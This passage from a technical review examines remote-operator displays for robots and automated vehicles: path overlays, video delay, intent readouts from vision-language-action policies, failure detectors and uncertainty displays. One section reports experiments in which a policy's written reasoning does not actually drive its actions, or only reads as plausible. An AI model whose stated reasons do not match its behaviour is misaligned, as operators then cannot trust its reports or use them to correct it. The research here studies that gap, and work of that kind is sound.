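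The study compared two places to draw the planned path and had no group without one, so it did not test whether seeing the path helps with projection. It was also small, and by the third freeze the dog was close enough for people to hear. Still, the result undermines the assumption that placing a path in the scene will by itself make it easier to understand.

Several other studies had favourable results but add less evidence. In *Seeing Thru Walls*, Gu (2021) showed 18 people a model of a robot that was out of sight round a corner, with an arrow for its planned direction. With the graphics, people felt safer and the task was done more efficiently. Sahin, Subramanian and Sahin, in *Using Augmented Reality to Enhance Worker Situational Awareness In Human Robot Interaction*, report that workers got better at predicting the position of a robot's tool in their blind spot.

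In a test of the phone app that NYU Tandon describes, 58 people viewed recorded or staged scenarios and answered questions. Their average awareness score was 86.5%, but without a score for people who lacked the graphics, we can't tell how much the app contributed. Mott, Reardon and colleagues (2021) also question how well researchers can measure situation awareness in people who only watch a task.

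All of these participants were co-workers or bystanders, or were standing in for them. People in those roles can assume the robot's movement is right and plan around it. An operator taking over has to judge whether the robot should be making that movement at all, and only the collision task tested anything like that judgment.

### Overlays on a remote operator's video

In the most relevant experiment with remote operation, the display marked the source of the trouble on the video but did not show the vehicle's intended path. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a thesis on controlling automated vehicles from a distance, describes software that looks for mistakes in a vehicle's perception. The vehicle's vision system labels each part of the camera image as road, car, sky and so on. A second neural network generates a realistic picture from those labels alone. Where the generated picture differs from the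 camera image, the labels are probably wrong, and the display puts a warning symbol next to that spot on the video.

To test the symbols, Graf had 15 people look at a simulated junction where roadworks blocked an automated vehicle's path. They had seven or ten seconds to work out why the vehicle had asked for help, then answered SAGAT questions. After seven seconds the average score was 40% with the symbols and 10% without. After ten seconds it was 80% with them and 37.5% without. Ratings of mental workload did not differ significantly.

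These differences are large, but each average comes from only four or five people, and the discussion in the thesis gives the last figure as 50%. The symbols also appeared next to what participants had to find, so the result is mostly about locating a fault, not explaining it. The equivalent for the shelf robot would be to mark the two boxes without showing their order.

*Evaluation of a User Interface Displaying Augmented Video Streams* (Schrank, Wilbrink and Oehl) tested ways of adding information to the video shown to people who assist automated vehicles remotely. The study measured performance, workload, situation awareness and usability, but the conference abstract gives no results.

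Other overlays predict where a vehicle will go once the operator is steering it. Graf describes two earlier designs. The Predictive Display marks on the delayed video where the vehicle should be by now, and the Free Corridor marks the path along which it will brake if the connection fails. Graf's own Predictive Corridor combines them and changes how the software estimates the curve of the vehicle's path. Earlier methods divided the vehicle's turning rate by its speed, using measurements that were already old when they reached the operator. The new method adds the operator's current steering input, which doesn't have to cross the network. In an initial test, it predicted the path better than the existing method at low speeds.

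Szafir describes a similar interface for drones, in which the operator flies a virtual ghost of the drone and sees where the real one will end up before it gets there. He reports that this kind of interface outperformed a commercial one. In another of his experiments, 48 people flew a drone around a room to photograph targets. Those who saw the outline of the camera's field of view drawn in the room averaged 141 seconds and 0.25 crashes, compared with 240 seconds and 2.17 crashes for those using the manufacturer's app. The participants were in control, as an operator is after a takeover, but they could also look directly at the drone.

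In all these designs, the line shows the result of the operator's commands, but before a takeover a nearly identical line would show the robot's plan. An operator who confuses the two could wait for the robot to follow the line by itself when nobody is steering it. The display should change the line's appearance when control passes to the operator.

### Misaligned and outdated drawings

Any error in $R$ or $\mathbf{t}$ puts the drawing in the wrong place. A rotation error of one degree shifts a point two metres away by about 3.5 centimetres. Rosen and colleagues noticed their headset's alignment drifting by several centimetres over a long session. Drift of that size hardly matters for a drone crossing a room, but if the boxes on the shelf are three centimetres thick, it would put the ghost's hands on the wrong box. The operator would then see what looked like a picking error whether or not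 the robot had made one.

To let the operator check the overlay, the software can draw the ghost in the arm's present position before drawing the future ones. If the ghost doesn't lie exactly over the real arm in the video, the operator knows not to trust the future positions.

Video delay causes a different error, which grows with speed. A vehicle moving at speed $v$ with a video delay of $\tau$ has travelled $v\tau$ since the camera took the picture on the screen. At 30 kilometres per hour, or 8.3 metres per second, and a delay of 0.3 seconds:

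$$8.3 \times 0.3 \approx 2.5 \text{ metres}$$

A parked van that looks 10 metres away on the operator's screen is really 7.5 metres away. If the operator's brake command takes another 0.1 seconds to arrive, the vehicle will have travelled 3.3 metres since the camera captured the image.

Turning worsens the misalignment caused by video delay. If the video is 0.3 seconds old and the vehicle is turning at 20 degrees per second, the vehicle has turned 6 degrees since the camera took the image. If the software draws the newest path on that image, the path will be about a metre off to the side at a distance of 10 metres. Software can prevent this by recording when the camera took each image and converting the path to the camera's position at that moment. The path will then line up with the road in the picture, though the picture will still be 0.3 seconds old.

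The delay matters little while the robot is standing still, because at zero speed it causes no distance error. Most remote takeovers are likely to begin this way. The delay matters again when the operator starts to move the robot, or if the upper box starts to slide.

A drawing can also go out of date when the planner replaces the plan. The planner that Rosen's team used is partly random, so it is very unlikely to produce the same trajectory twice, even for the same start and goal. If an operator approves a path and the software then plans again before moving, the arm may take a route that nobody has inspected. Rosen's system avoids this by storing the trajectory it displays and carrying out that same one on approval. A vehicle in traffic can't work that way because it has to keep revising its plan, so its display can at best erase each path as soon as a new one replaces it.

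When a robot has stopped, its latest plan may be the one that caused the failure. The shelf robot's planner still holds a trajectory for pulling the box out, and a new one would probably be much the same because it would use the same mistaken record of which box is on top. Drawing the trajectory is useful because it warns the operator what will happen if the robot resumes. But it also looks like a recommendation, particularly to an operator who has used the same display to approve good plans all week. A label such as "Stopped: abandoned plan" would help, but it would have to change if the path now showed what the robot would do on resuming.

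### Why the robot chose the path

A displayed path shows the robot's decision but not the reason for it. If a stopped vehicle's path bends left around an empty patch of road, its software may have detected an obstacle that isn't there, its map may list a lane closure, or it may be preparing to turn. The path looks the same in all three cases, but the operator should respond differently to each.

The shelf robot's ghost arms are just as ambiguous. They would pull backwards in the same way if the robot had chosen the right box but the box had snagged. So the drawing shows the operator what the robot will do next, but not why. In the RoboLeader experiment, people who saw suggested routes without reasons accepted about half of the wrong ones. A drawn path on its own is similar, because it also gives no reason.

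The video behind the path can narrow the possibilities, however. The robot plans its path from its own record of the scene, so when the ghost arm passes through an object visible in the video, the planner probably had no record of that object or had it in the wrong place. The shelf robot's ghost would lift its box slightly as it pulled, moving through the space where the tilted upper box is lying. An operator who noticed this would have good reason to suspect the robot's vision before its grip. The overlap would be easier to spot in a flat image if the display also outlined what the software had recorded as the upper box.

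## Whether end-to-end learned robot policies can expose their intent

A display can draw a robot's planned path only if the robot has a planner, and many newer robots don't. They run on a *policy*, a function (often a neural network) that turns the robot's observations into actions. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers call it end-to-end because it learns the whole step from image to movement.

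If the shelf robot ran on such a policy, its software might contain no path out of the shelf and no label reading "upper box". The policy would only have to produce the next short run of movements, called an *action chunk*, before the robot took new pictures and the policy computed another. Researchers have several ways to get more information from a policy, but most were developed to improve the robot's performance rather than to inform an operator.

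### How far ahead an action chunk reaches

The time a chunk covers is the number of actions in it divided by the rate at which the robot carries them out. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from NVIDIA that outputs 64 future positions, spaced at 10 per second:

$$\frac{64}{10} = 6.4 \text{ seconds}$$

At 30 kilometres per hour the car covers about 53 metres in that time, so a drawing of the chunk would show an operator most of a turn or a swerve round an obstacle.

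A robot arm's chunk can be much shorter. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm policy that outputs ten actions at a time, or one second of movement at an assumed ten actions per second. If the shelf robot needed three seconds to pull the box clear, the drawing would end with the box a third of the way out. If the hands were still approaching the shelf, the chunk might look the same whichever box they were heading for.

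Unlike every other output, the action chunk is the actual command, so an operator doesn't have to wonder whether it reflects what the robot will do, at least until the next chunk replaces it. It is also quick to draw. Each DeepThinkVLA action has seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The software adds the movements to the hand's current position and draws the result like any planned path, so the only delay is the drawing. After a stop, the software can run the policy on the current images with the motors disabled and draw what the robot would do on resuming.

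### Sampling several chunks

Many of these policies start from random noise and gradually turn it into a movement, so running one again on the same images gives a slightly different chunk. A display could draw several of them together. If five chunks pull the lower box out and one pushes it back in, the operator learns that the robot will probably pull again but might not. (The spread between samples can also serve as a measure of doubt.)

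The delay depends on what the software has to repeat. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds for a full step, including about 9 to generate the trajectory. Five extra trajectories from the same images and reasoning should add less than 50 milliseconds. Generating new reasoning each time is slower. When Karnik and colleagues sampled four reasoning texts from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, and kept the best one, each step took 2.2 seconds. With 32 texts from DeepThinkVLA, each step took 4.5 seconds. These delays are long for a moving car, but an operator looking at a stopped robot could wait.

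Software can also use sampled action sequences to keep the robot to its stated plan. In *Do What You Say* (2025), the policy writes a plan and generates several action sequences, and a separate vision-language model picks the sequence whose outcome best matches the plan. The plan on the operator's screen would then be more likely to match what the robot does next. This only works if at least one of the sequences fits the plan.

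### Subtasks and written reasoning

Text can describe a goal well beyond the end of a chunk. In some systems, a high-level language model breaks the instruction into subtasks, such as "pick up the upper box", and passes each one to a policy that controls the arm. This text already exists, so showing it adds almost no delay. It describes what the robot is trying to do but not why, and the arm's policy may not do what the text describes.

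In *embodied chain-of-thought*, the policy itself writes the text. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a policy to restate the task before each action, list a plan, pick the current subtask with a short reason, and name the next movement, such as "move left". The policy then gives the gripper's position in the image and a labelled box around each object. An operator could see all of this overlaid on the video.

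In 314 trials per policy with a real arm, the reasoning raised the success rate from 44% to 66% with the camera in its usual place and from 30% to 64% with the camera moved. In one failure, the policy labeled a hammer as the screwdriver it was supposed to pick up. The shelf robot made the same kind of mistake, and an operator could have spotted this one in seconds.

Generating the reasoning slowed the policy, which had to produce 350 tokens (pieces of text or coded numbers) per step, compared with seven for the version without reasoning. Keeping the higher-level text fixed for five steps made the policy 24% faster, and having a second copy of the policy update the text in the background made it 40% faster. With either method, the text on an operator's screen could be a few steps out of date.

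Zawalski and colleagues also trained a version that wrote down its next four gripper positions, which they describe as a rough preview for operators. These positions are a forecast, whereas a chunk consists of commands. This version succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, compared with 69% for the original. It also kept its object boxes fixed for several steps, so the preview may not have caused the drop.

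Alpamayo-R1 generates much less text, typically a sentence or two linking a driving decision to its cause, such as stopping because a light is red. Generating about 40 tokens raises the total processing time from 29 to 99 milliseconds, which NVIDIA considers fast enough for driving. In difficult scenes, the reasoning reduced the error in the planned path by 12%.

Newer policies may not write out their reasoning while they work. ERVLA, the policy in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), learns from reasoning text during training but normally acts without it, because errors in long texts carried over into the actions. It completed 86.9% of tasks on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with changed lighting, layouts and viewpoints. Designers can switch the text back on, but the robot is then no longer acting in its normal mode.

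In the same study, training a policy with descriptions of movement raised its success rate by 4.1 percentage points, while using subtasks or goals alone lowered it slightly. This is unfortunate for operators, because a developer who keeps only the text that improves performance will keep "move left", which an operator can already see from a drawn chunk, but may drop "pick up the upper box", which the operator can't see.

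### Predicted images

Some policies predict what the scene should look like later. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robot manipulation, describes a policy that generates an image of its next subgoal before choosing its actions. Other systems use a *world model*, a network that takes the current scene and a proposed series of actions, then generates a video of the likely result. An operator could view the predicted image or video beside the live picture.

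At the shelf, a goal image might show one box in the robot's hands and the other lying flat on the shelf. The live video would show the other box tilted on top of the one being pulled, and the operator could spot the fault by comparing the two images, without any text. This would work less well if the predicted image was blurry or left out the second box. Generating an image also takes much more computation than generating a sentence, so the delay is probably longer. Since a generated image can look like a photograph, the display would have to mark it clearly as a prediction.

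Some policies predict the future in a form that a person can't view. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) distinguishes methods that generate images from those that predict only *latent* states, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene for the network. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) predicts future latent states and then computes its actions from them. These predictions are something like an expected outcome, but an operator would need another network to turn them into a picture.

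### Probing the policy's activations

When a policy produces no text or pictures, researchers can still examine its *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict one fact from them. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the usual steps. Researchers run recorded examples through the policy, save the activations at each layer, label each moment with the fact they want, and fit a linear function from the activations to the labels. Applying the probe adds very little computation and doesn't change what the robot does.

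Probes could in principle show how a policy represents what matters most at the shelf, which is which box is on top of the other. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained probes on all 33 layers of the OpenVLA policy. Some labels described whether one object was on another, and others which object the robot should move towards. If a probe like this output "box A is on box B" when the video showed the reverse, the operator would know that the policy was representing the stack incorrectly.

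The published accuracies are not high enough to rely on in a takeover. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports 71.9% accuracy in identifying which of four tasks a robot was doing from the activations of the policy π0.5. The parts of the network that separated the tasks hardly overlapped with those that most affected the movement. This suggests that a probe can detect a goal separately from the current motion, but also that the signal it detects may have little effect on that motion.

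*Act with Intent* (2026) tested a related readout, which used a representation of intent extracted from the policy to pick out a matching image of the outcome. It was right 72.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 59.1% when the researchers set the intent to zero, and to 41.8% when they inserted the intent from another task. The readout therefore depended on the intent, but it was still right more than half the time without it, so much of the answer must have come from the other inputs.

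A probe can also detect only what its labels covered. If nobody labelled which box lay on top, the probe can't show that the robot has mixed up their order. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the policy uses it.

### Changing the text to see whether the actions change

Written reasoning raises the same problem. A displayed reason or plan is *faithful* if it actually determines the robot's actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from usefulness, because training a policy to write reasons can improve its driving even if those reasons do not determine each action.

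An end-to-end learned policy that writes out its reasoning may not act on that reasoning. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that produces the trajectory receives the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the reasoning text. It could work out a path from the images without using the text.

To test whether a model's text influences its actions, researchers replace or remove the text, keep everything else the same, and check whether the actions change. Comparing the text with the movement isn't enough, since both might follow independently from the same image. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *VLADriveBench*, using driving models in the CARLA simulator. As a control, they first fed each model's own text back into it, which changed nothing.

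In one of the models, ORION, the text affected the driving, but not through its meaning. ORION's stated action matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene, which made the model look faithful. Inserting a text that had made it brake into a scene with an empty road shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps. But shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4%), and repeating the single word "depicts" had a stronger one. A text telling the car to accelerate also made it brake.

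Alpamayo 1.5 gave the opposite result. Its text matched its driving less often, partly because the car slowed down early and the text kept calling for braking when the car had almost stopped. But when the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian or a stopped car, the model slowed down, and when they inserted text about accelerating, it planned to go further. Inserting the false stopped car reduced the distance it travelled in 5.9 seconds by 20 metres.

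The text could also override what the cameras showed. When there was a pedestrian near the kerb but the text said the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without this intervention. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these effects are an upper bound, because Alpamayo learned from real roads and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. Even so, text seems likely to have more influence when the image is hard to interpret, which is also when a robot is more likely to need an operator.

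Karnik and colleagues found the same contrast between policies when they corrected mistakes in the text. For Alpamayo 1.5, corrections raised the share of accurate reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and cut collisions in a set of 300 difficult scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning also became more accurate, but its success rate stayed at about 78%. They then gave DeepThinkVLA different texts on the same 100 attempts:

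| Reasoning text | Tasks completed | Chunks with a changed gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | None |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Objects misidentified | 87% | 25.8% |
| Stated action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. Changing the text changed the gripper commands, but reversing the stated action changed them no more than deleting the text did. When the text was left unedited and described an upcoming grasp or release, the gripper moved as described in 9.0% of the following chunks, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. After text describing a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. Some of the text may have referred to a later chunk,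 but that can't explain this result.

However, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that text does steer DeepThinkVLA in some tasks. They used ten tabletop tasks that all begin with the same scene, so the picture alone doesn't determine the task. When they named the wrong object in the instruction, the policy usually failed. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the policy would have written for the right one, success rose by 47.8 percentage points but remained 38.0 points below normal. With the right instruction and the wrong object in the reasoning, success fell by 20.8 points.

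The two results are partly compatible. In the tests by Karnik's team the instruction was always correct, so the reasoning may have added little. That doesn't explain the 20.8-point loss, which also happened with a correct instruction. Trinh and colleagues also edited the text differently, changing every object name, often to something that wasn't in the scene, while Karnik's team altered one type of claim at a time. An operator can't judge how far to rely on a robot's text just by knowing which policy it runs, because the same policy's text may be a good guide to one task and a poor guide to another.

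### Usable intent or plausible text

One argument for treating these outputs as usable intent is that correcting them can improve the robot's performance. In a test by Zawalski and colleagues, a person could interrupt the robot once per attempt with a remark such as "release the mushroom now!". A language model rewrote the robot's reasoning to match, and the success rate on difficult tasks rose from 32% to 80%. That would be hard to explain if the reasoning had no influence on the robot's actions. Such corrections are also close to the two-way transparency recommended in the revised SAT model.

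Training can also strengthen the link between a model's text and its path. NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 when the two agreed, and their agreement score rose from 0.62 to 0.85. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained similarly, responded to inserted text three to five times as strongly as the released version of R1 that Nguyen's team tested, though it also had a better vision-language model and more data.

A policy's written explanations may not reveal its intent, because of how its training examples are made. Zawalski's team couldn't record what the people demonstrating the tasks had been thinking, so they used software to detect which way the arm moved and a language model to write a reason that fitted. A policy trained on such examples learns to write plausible explanations, whether or not they describe its own computation. Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning can also make it less informative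 about what the machine will do. When NVIDIA's researchers did this with a driving policy, the reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement with the car's path fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

Foutter and colleagues found a similar gap when an annotator compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after that kind of training. The planned paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) still calls it an open question whether driving models' explanations reflect causal reasoning or are just fluent descriptions.

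Neither side is right about every policy, and the answer also depends on what the operator wants the text for. Text that usually matches what the robot does is enough for predicting its next movement. ORION's text would be quite good for this, although the car's driving doesn't depend on what the text means. To correct the robot by editing its text, the operator needs a policy like Alpamayo 1.5, but a wrong edit can also cause a crash. Diagnosing a failure demands more of the text, because the reason it gives has to be the real one.

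Researchers have tested stated reasons least. Most experiments changed the stated action or object and measured the robot's movement. Foutter's team came closer to testing reasons by editing the camera image. If the stated reason for a car's lane change is a fallen tree, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the image. Training a model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent made it respond 1.6 times as well to such edited images as a leading existing model.

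Comparing the shelf robot's text, "holding upper box", with the video is a weaker check if the robot runs an end-to-end policy. The text could be wrong even though the part of the policy that moves the arms had the order of the boxes right and failed for another reason. This is a realistic worry, since 31% of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what it was holding were incorrect.

The software could give the operator some help by rerunning the policy with the text corrected and the motors off. If the new action chunk would push the lower box back in, the mistaken label probably caused the movement. If the chunk hardly changes, the label may have had little effect. The software would also need to try a few irrelevant edits for comparison, because DeepThinkVLA's actions changed even when the text was gibberish.

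A search found no studies that showed any of these outputs to an operator taking over. The closest studies are about control. In *Assistron* (2026), people stepped in to help a running policy rearrange objects, and they spent half as much time actively controlling the robot as they did with a joystick alone. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), people nudged a policy with key presses while it swapped two sponges between plates. Zawalski's correction experiment also had a person step in. It measured whether the robot then succeeded, but not how long the person took to see what was wrong or how often the robot's text led them to the wrong explanation.

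## Showing how uncertain the robot is

An operator who reads "holding upper box" has more reason to check it if the display also shows that the robot is only 55% sure. Showing uncertainty can help an operator decide which part of a display to question, or get ready before anything fails. But it only helps if the robot tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The shelf robot may have been quite confident about which box was on top.

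A robot can be uncertain about several things at once, and its software calculates each uncertainty differently. The SAT model, however, includes uncertainty as one extra item on a display.

### What the robot can be unsure about

One is what it sees. A vision network gives each object a label and a confidence. Its last layer produces a raw score $z_i$ for each possible label, and the software typically converts these scores into numbers that add up to one:

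$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "upper box" scores 4 and "lower box" scores 1, the confidence in "upper box" is 95%.

A mobile robot's estimate of its own position is also uncertain. Its software stores the estimate with a *covariance*, a small table of numbers that describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. The covariance grows as the robot moves, because wheels slip, and shrinks when the robot recognises a landmark. A display can draw it as an ellipse around the robot, and the size of the ellipse determines how likely it is to contain the true position. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equal in all directions, a circle one standard deviation in radius contains the true position only 39% of the time. A circle that contains it 95% of the time is about two and a half times as wide. The calculation also assumes that the robot recognised the right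 landmark, so in a stockroom with identical aisles the display could show a tiny ellipse in the wrong aisle.

Software can estimate how uncertain the robot is about its next action by measuring the spread between sampled action chunks, or between the outputs of several separately trained policies. *SAFE (2025)*, which describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, reports that generating ten samples instead of one slowed the policy π0 by a factor of 1.5 and a variant, π0-FAST, by a factor of 2.2.

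A method that needs less computation compares successive action chunks, which overlap because a policy usually plans further ahead than the robot moves before planning again. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much two successive chunks differ where they overlap. It divides the difference by the arm's speed, because a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work, and averages the result over time, because one change of plan is normal.

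Disagreement between a policy's sampled actions doesn't always mean the robot is likely to fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that these policies learn many different ways of acting, so two samples may differ even though both would work. Samples can also agree when the robot is failing, because, according to *Rewind-IL* (2026), a policy in an unfamiliar state often keeps producing consistent actions while making no progress. The shelf robot might well do this, with every sampled action pulling the same wrong box.

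Finally, a separate program called a *failure detector* monitors the policy as it works and outputs a score that should rise when the task is going wrong.

### Why raw confidence can mislead

A system's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90% of the labels given with 90% confidence are correct. Raw network confidence is often poorly calibrated because training keeps pushing up the score of the correct label, even when that label already has the highest score. If the scores 4 and 1 double to 8 and 2, the top label stays the same but its confidence rises from 95% to 99.8%. A large network can keep raising its confidence this way on its training images without becoming more accurate on new ones. It also has to divide all its confidence among the labels it was trained on, so it may confidently label a crumpled bag as a box if it has no label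 for bags.

Engineers can partly correct this overconfidence with images kept out of the training set. If labels with 95% confidence are right 82% of the time, dividing the raw scores by two before converting them to percentages lowers the stated confidence to 82%. The correction holds only for images like the ones they used.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can mislead an operator at a takeover, because the operator mostly sees the robot when something has gone wrong. As an invented example, suppose the shelf robot labels 1,000 boxes with 90% confidence and labels 900 of them correctly. It stops on 2% of the picks with a correct label (18 stops) and on half of those with a wrong label (50 stops). The label is correct in only 26% of the 68 stops the operator is called to, but the display still shows 90%. Designers should therefore check calibration separately for the picks where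 the robot stops.

### Setting an alarm threshold

A failure score of 0.7 means little until someone decides how high a score should trigger an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold using recorded runs. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest failure score in each, and want false alarms in no more than 10% of successful runs. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and calculate which one to use:

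$$(99 + 1) \times (1 - 0.10) = 90$$

The alarm goes off when a score exceeds the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded scores. If the next successful run is like the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions: below all 99 scores, between two adjacent ones, or above them all. Ten of those positions are above the 90th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

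The added 1 counts the new run, and it matters when there are few recordings. With ten, taking 90% of them would put the threshold at the ninth score. Two of the 11 possible positions for the new run's score lie above that, so the false-alarm rate would be 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction and so describes its error level as approximate.

The method limits false alarms no matter how bad the detector is. A detector that produced random numbers would also raise a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, but it would catch only about 10% of failures. The engineers used only successful runs to set the threshold, so it does not limit missed failures.

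The limit can also fail when conditions change. New packaging or low sun through a window might raise the scores of good runs. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, repeated a simulated experiment 14 times, dividing the data differently each time. On tasks like those used for calibration, standard conformal thresholds kept to the false-alarm limit in 57% to 71% of the repetitions. Some overshoot is expected, because the method controls the average false-alarm rate over many possible calibration sets, and any one set can produce a rate slightly above the limit. On unfamiliar tasks, the thresholds kept to the limit in at most 21% of the repetitions.

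Podolinsky's team also developed a detector, VLA-TUG, whose threshold limits both false alarms and failures not caught in time. Setting the threshold also requires recordings of failed runs, and the method gives no threshold when the data can't support both limits, which happened in four to seven of the 14 repetitions. When it did give one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, depending on how strict it was, and the other limit held in 57% to 90%. These results are much better than the standard method's, but an operator still couldn't treat the limits as guarantees.

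When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector has a low false-alarm rate. If a robot fails in 5% of its runs, and the detector catches 80% of those failures but also raises an alarm in 10% of successful runs, then 1,000 runs produce 40 real alarms and 95 false ones. Only about 30% of the alarms are real, and an operator who keeps connecting to healthy robots will probably start responding more slowly.

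Some false alarms come from events that are unusual but harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes unusual events to a vision-language model that filters out the harmless ones, and reports a 17% gain in accuracy on one test set.

### How well failure detectors work on learned policies

The *SAFE* detector is a small network that takes a policy's activations as input. The researchers trained it on recorded successes and failures from several tasks, then tested it on tasks not used in training. They measured the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The table gives averages for the tasks not used in training, in simulation.

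| Source of the failure score | Failed run scores higher |
|---|---|
| Policy's confidence in its own action tokens | 54–62% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 62–71% |
| Disagreement between successive chunks | 65–74% |
| Comparison with activations from past successes and failures | 58–74% |
| The SAFE detector | 77–78% |

The policy's own confidence was generally the weakest signal. It was available for only two of the policies tested, but SAFE also averaged 77% to 78% on those two. These figures measure how well a score ranks runs, not whether it is calibrated. A detector could score every failure above every success and still output 0.9 for runs that fail half the time.

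SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the early part when the robot was doing fine. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead took a small share of the training runs and marked when things went wrong in them. On unfamiliar tasks with π0, their best detector scored 90.5% at telling failing moments from normal ones, against 76.6% for the better version of SAFE. With another policy, OpenVLA, it scored 63% to 67%, no better than SAFE, and it was close to guessing at separating whole failed runs from successful ones.

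Results also varied by policy on real robots. Seligmann and colleagues combined disagreement between chunks with a measure of how unfamiliar the policy's activations were. On a task with cups, the combination scored 0.93 out of 1 with one policy and 0.63 with another. The score reflects the share of alarms that were right and the share of failures caught. It also depends on how often each policy failed, which may explain part of the gap. With the first policy, disagreement worked better than unfamiliarity on the cup task but worse on a task with a drawer.

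An accurate alarm is of limited use to an operator if it comes too late. *ActProbe* (2026) reports alarms before failures become visible. Ma and colleagues found that, at their detector's most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average start of failure. But averages can hide late alarms, because a few very early ones offset them.

Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an alarm only if it came by the time the run visibly went wrong or needed help. They averaged the share of failures caught across false-alarm rates from zero to 40%. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TUG caught 39% to 48% of failures in simulation but only 26% on a real robot. On familiar real-robot tasks, it caught 48%. Random alarms would catch at most 20%.

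An alarm at the exact moment of failure also counted as timely, so even these successes may have left an operator no time to prepare. None of these measures shows how many seconds of warning an operator would get. This is a serious gap for takeovers, because Mutzenich's participants needed about six seconds at a monitor just to judge a simple traffic scene.

It is also hard to say which detector is best. Detectors tend to do well in the papers that introduce them, and developers have little reason to tune a competitor's detector as carefully as their own. *ActProbe* reports a 9% lead over other detectors in early detection on unfamiliar tasks. But when Podolinsky's team tested the ActProbe detector on unfamiliar simulated tasks, it caught only 14% to 30% of failures in time, while FailureSpot caught 20% to 45%.

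### Gauges, highlights, alternative paths and words

A single gauge is the simplest display. It combines everything into one level, such as a bar that drops from green to red, and an operator can watch several robots' gauges at once.

Highlights show uncertainty on the video, for example by colouring each object's outline according to the detector's confidence. They draw the operator's attention to a mislabelled object only if the detector's confidence in that label is low. If the shelf robot's label had 95% confidence, the wrongly chosen box would have a reassuring green outline. The warning symbols in Graf's thesis partly avoid this problem because a second network checks the labels, so the symbols can appear even where the vision software gives a wrong label high confidence.

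Drawing alternative paths, such as ghost arms for several sampled action chunks, shows uncertainty about the action. But the paths may spread widely only because there are several good ways to take the same box, and if they all lead to the wrong box, the display will make the robot look certain.

A display can describe the problem in words, such as "Not sure which box is on top." This is probably the quickest format for diagnosis, but the software must measure that particular uncertainty separately, and generated text can be wrong.

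Little research compares these four formats directly, but Chen and colleagues reviewed work on presenting uncertainty in other fields. They concluded that people generally judge relative uncertainty more easily from graphics than from numbers. People are especially likely to misread extreme probabilities, and their judgments depend on the scale used. A rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase.

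The studies in the review by Chen's team don't all favour graphics or more detail. In one, by Erev and colleagues, people made better bets on basketball games with verbal cues than with numerical probabilities. Bass and colleagues found that showing the likely spread in an aircraft's speed and heading worked better for air traffic control than giving the automation's single probability, but adding the projected path didn't significantly improve accuracy. De Visser and colleagues combined five kinds of information about risk and trust in one icon. Chen's team thought the icon had too many combinations to remember and that some looked almost identical.

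### Uncertainty displays in takeover experiments

The best-known takeover experiments tested general indicators of uncertainty in cars. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a symbol of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear. Drivers who had seen the symbol kept a longer time to collision when the automation failed, and they trusted the automation more.

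In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) showed system uncertainty with seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to.

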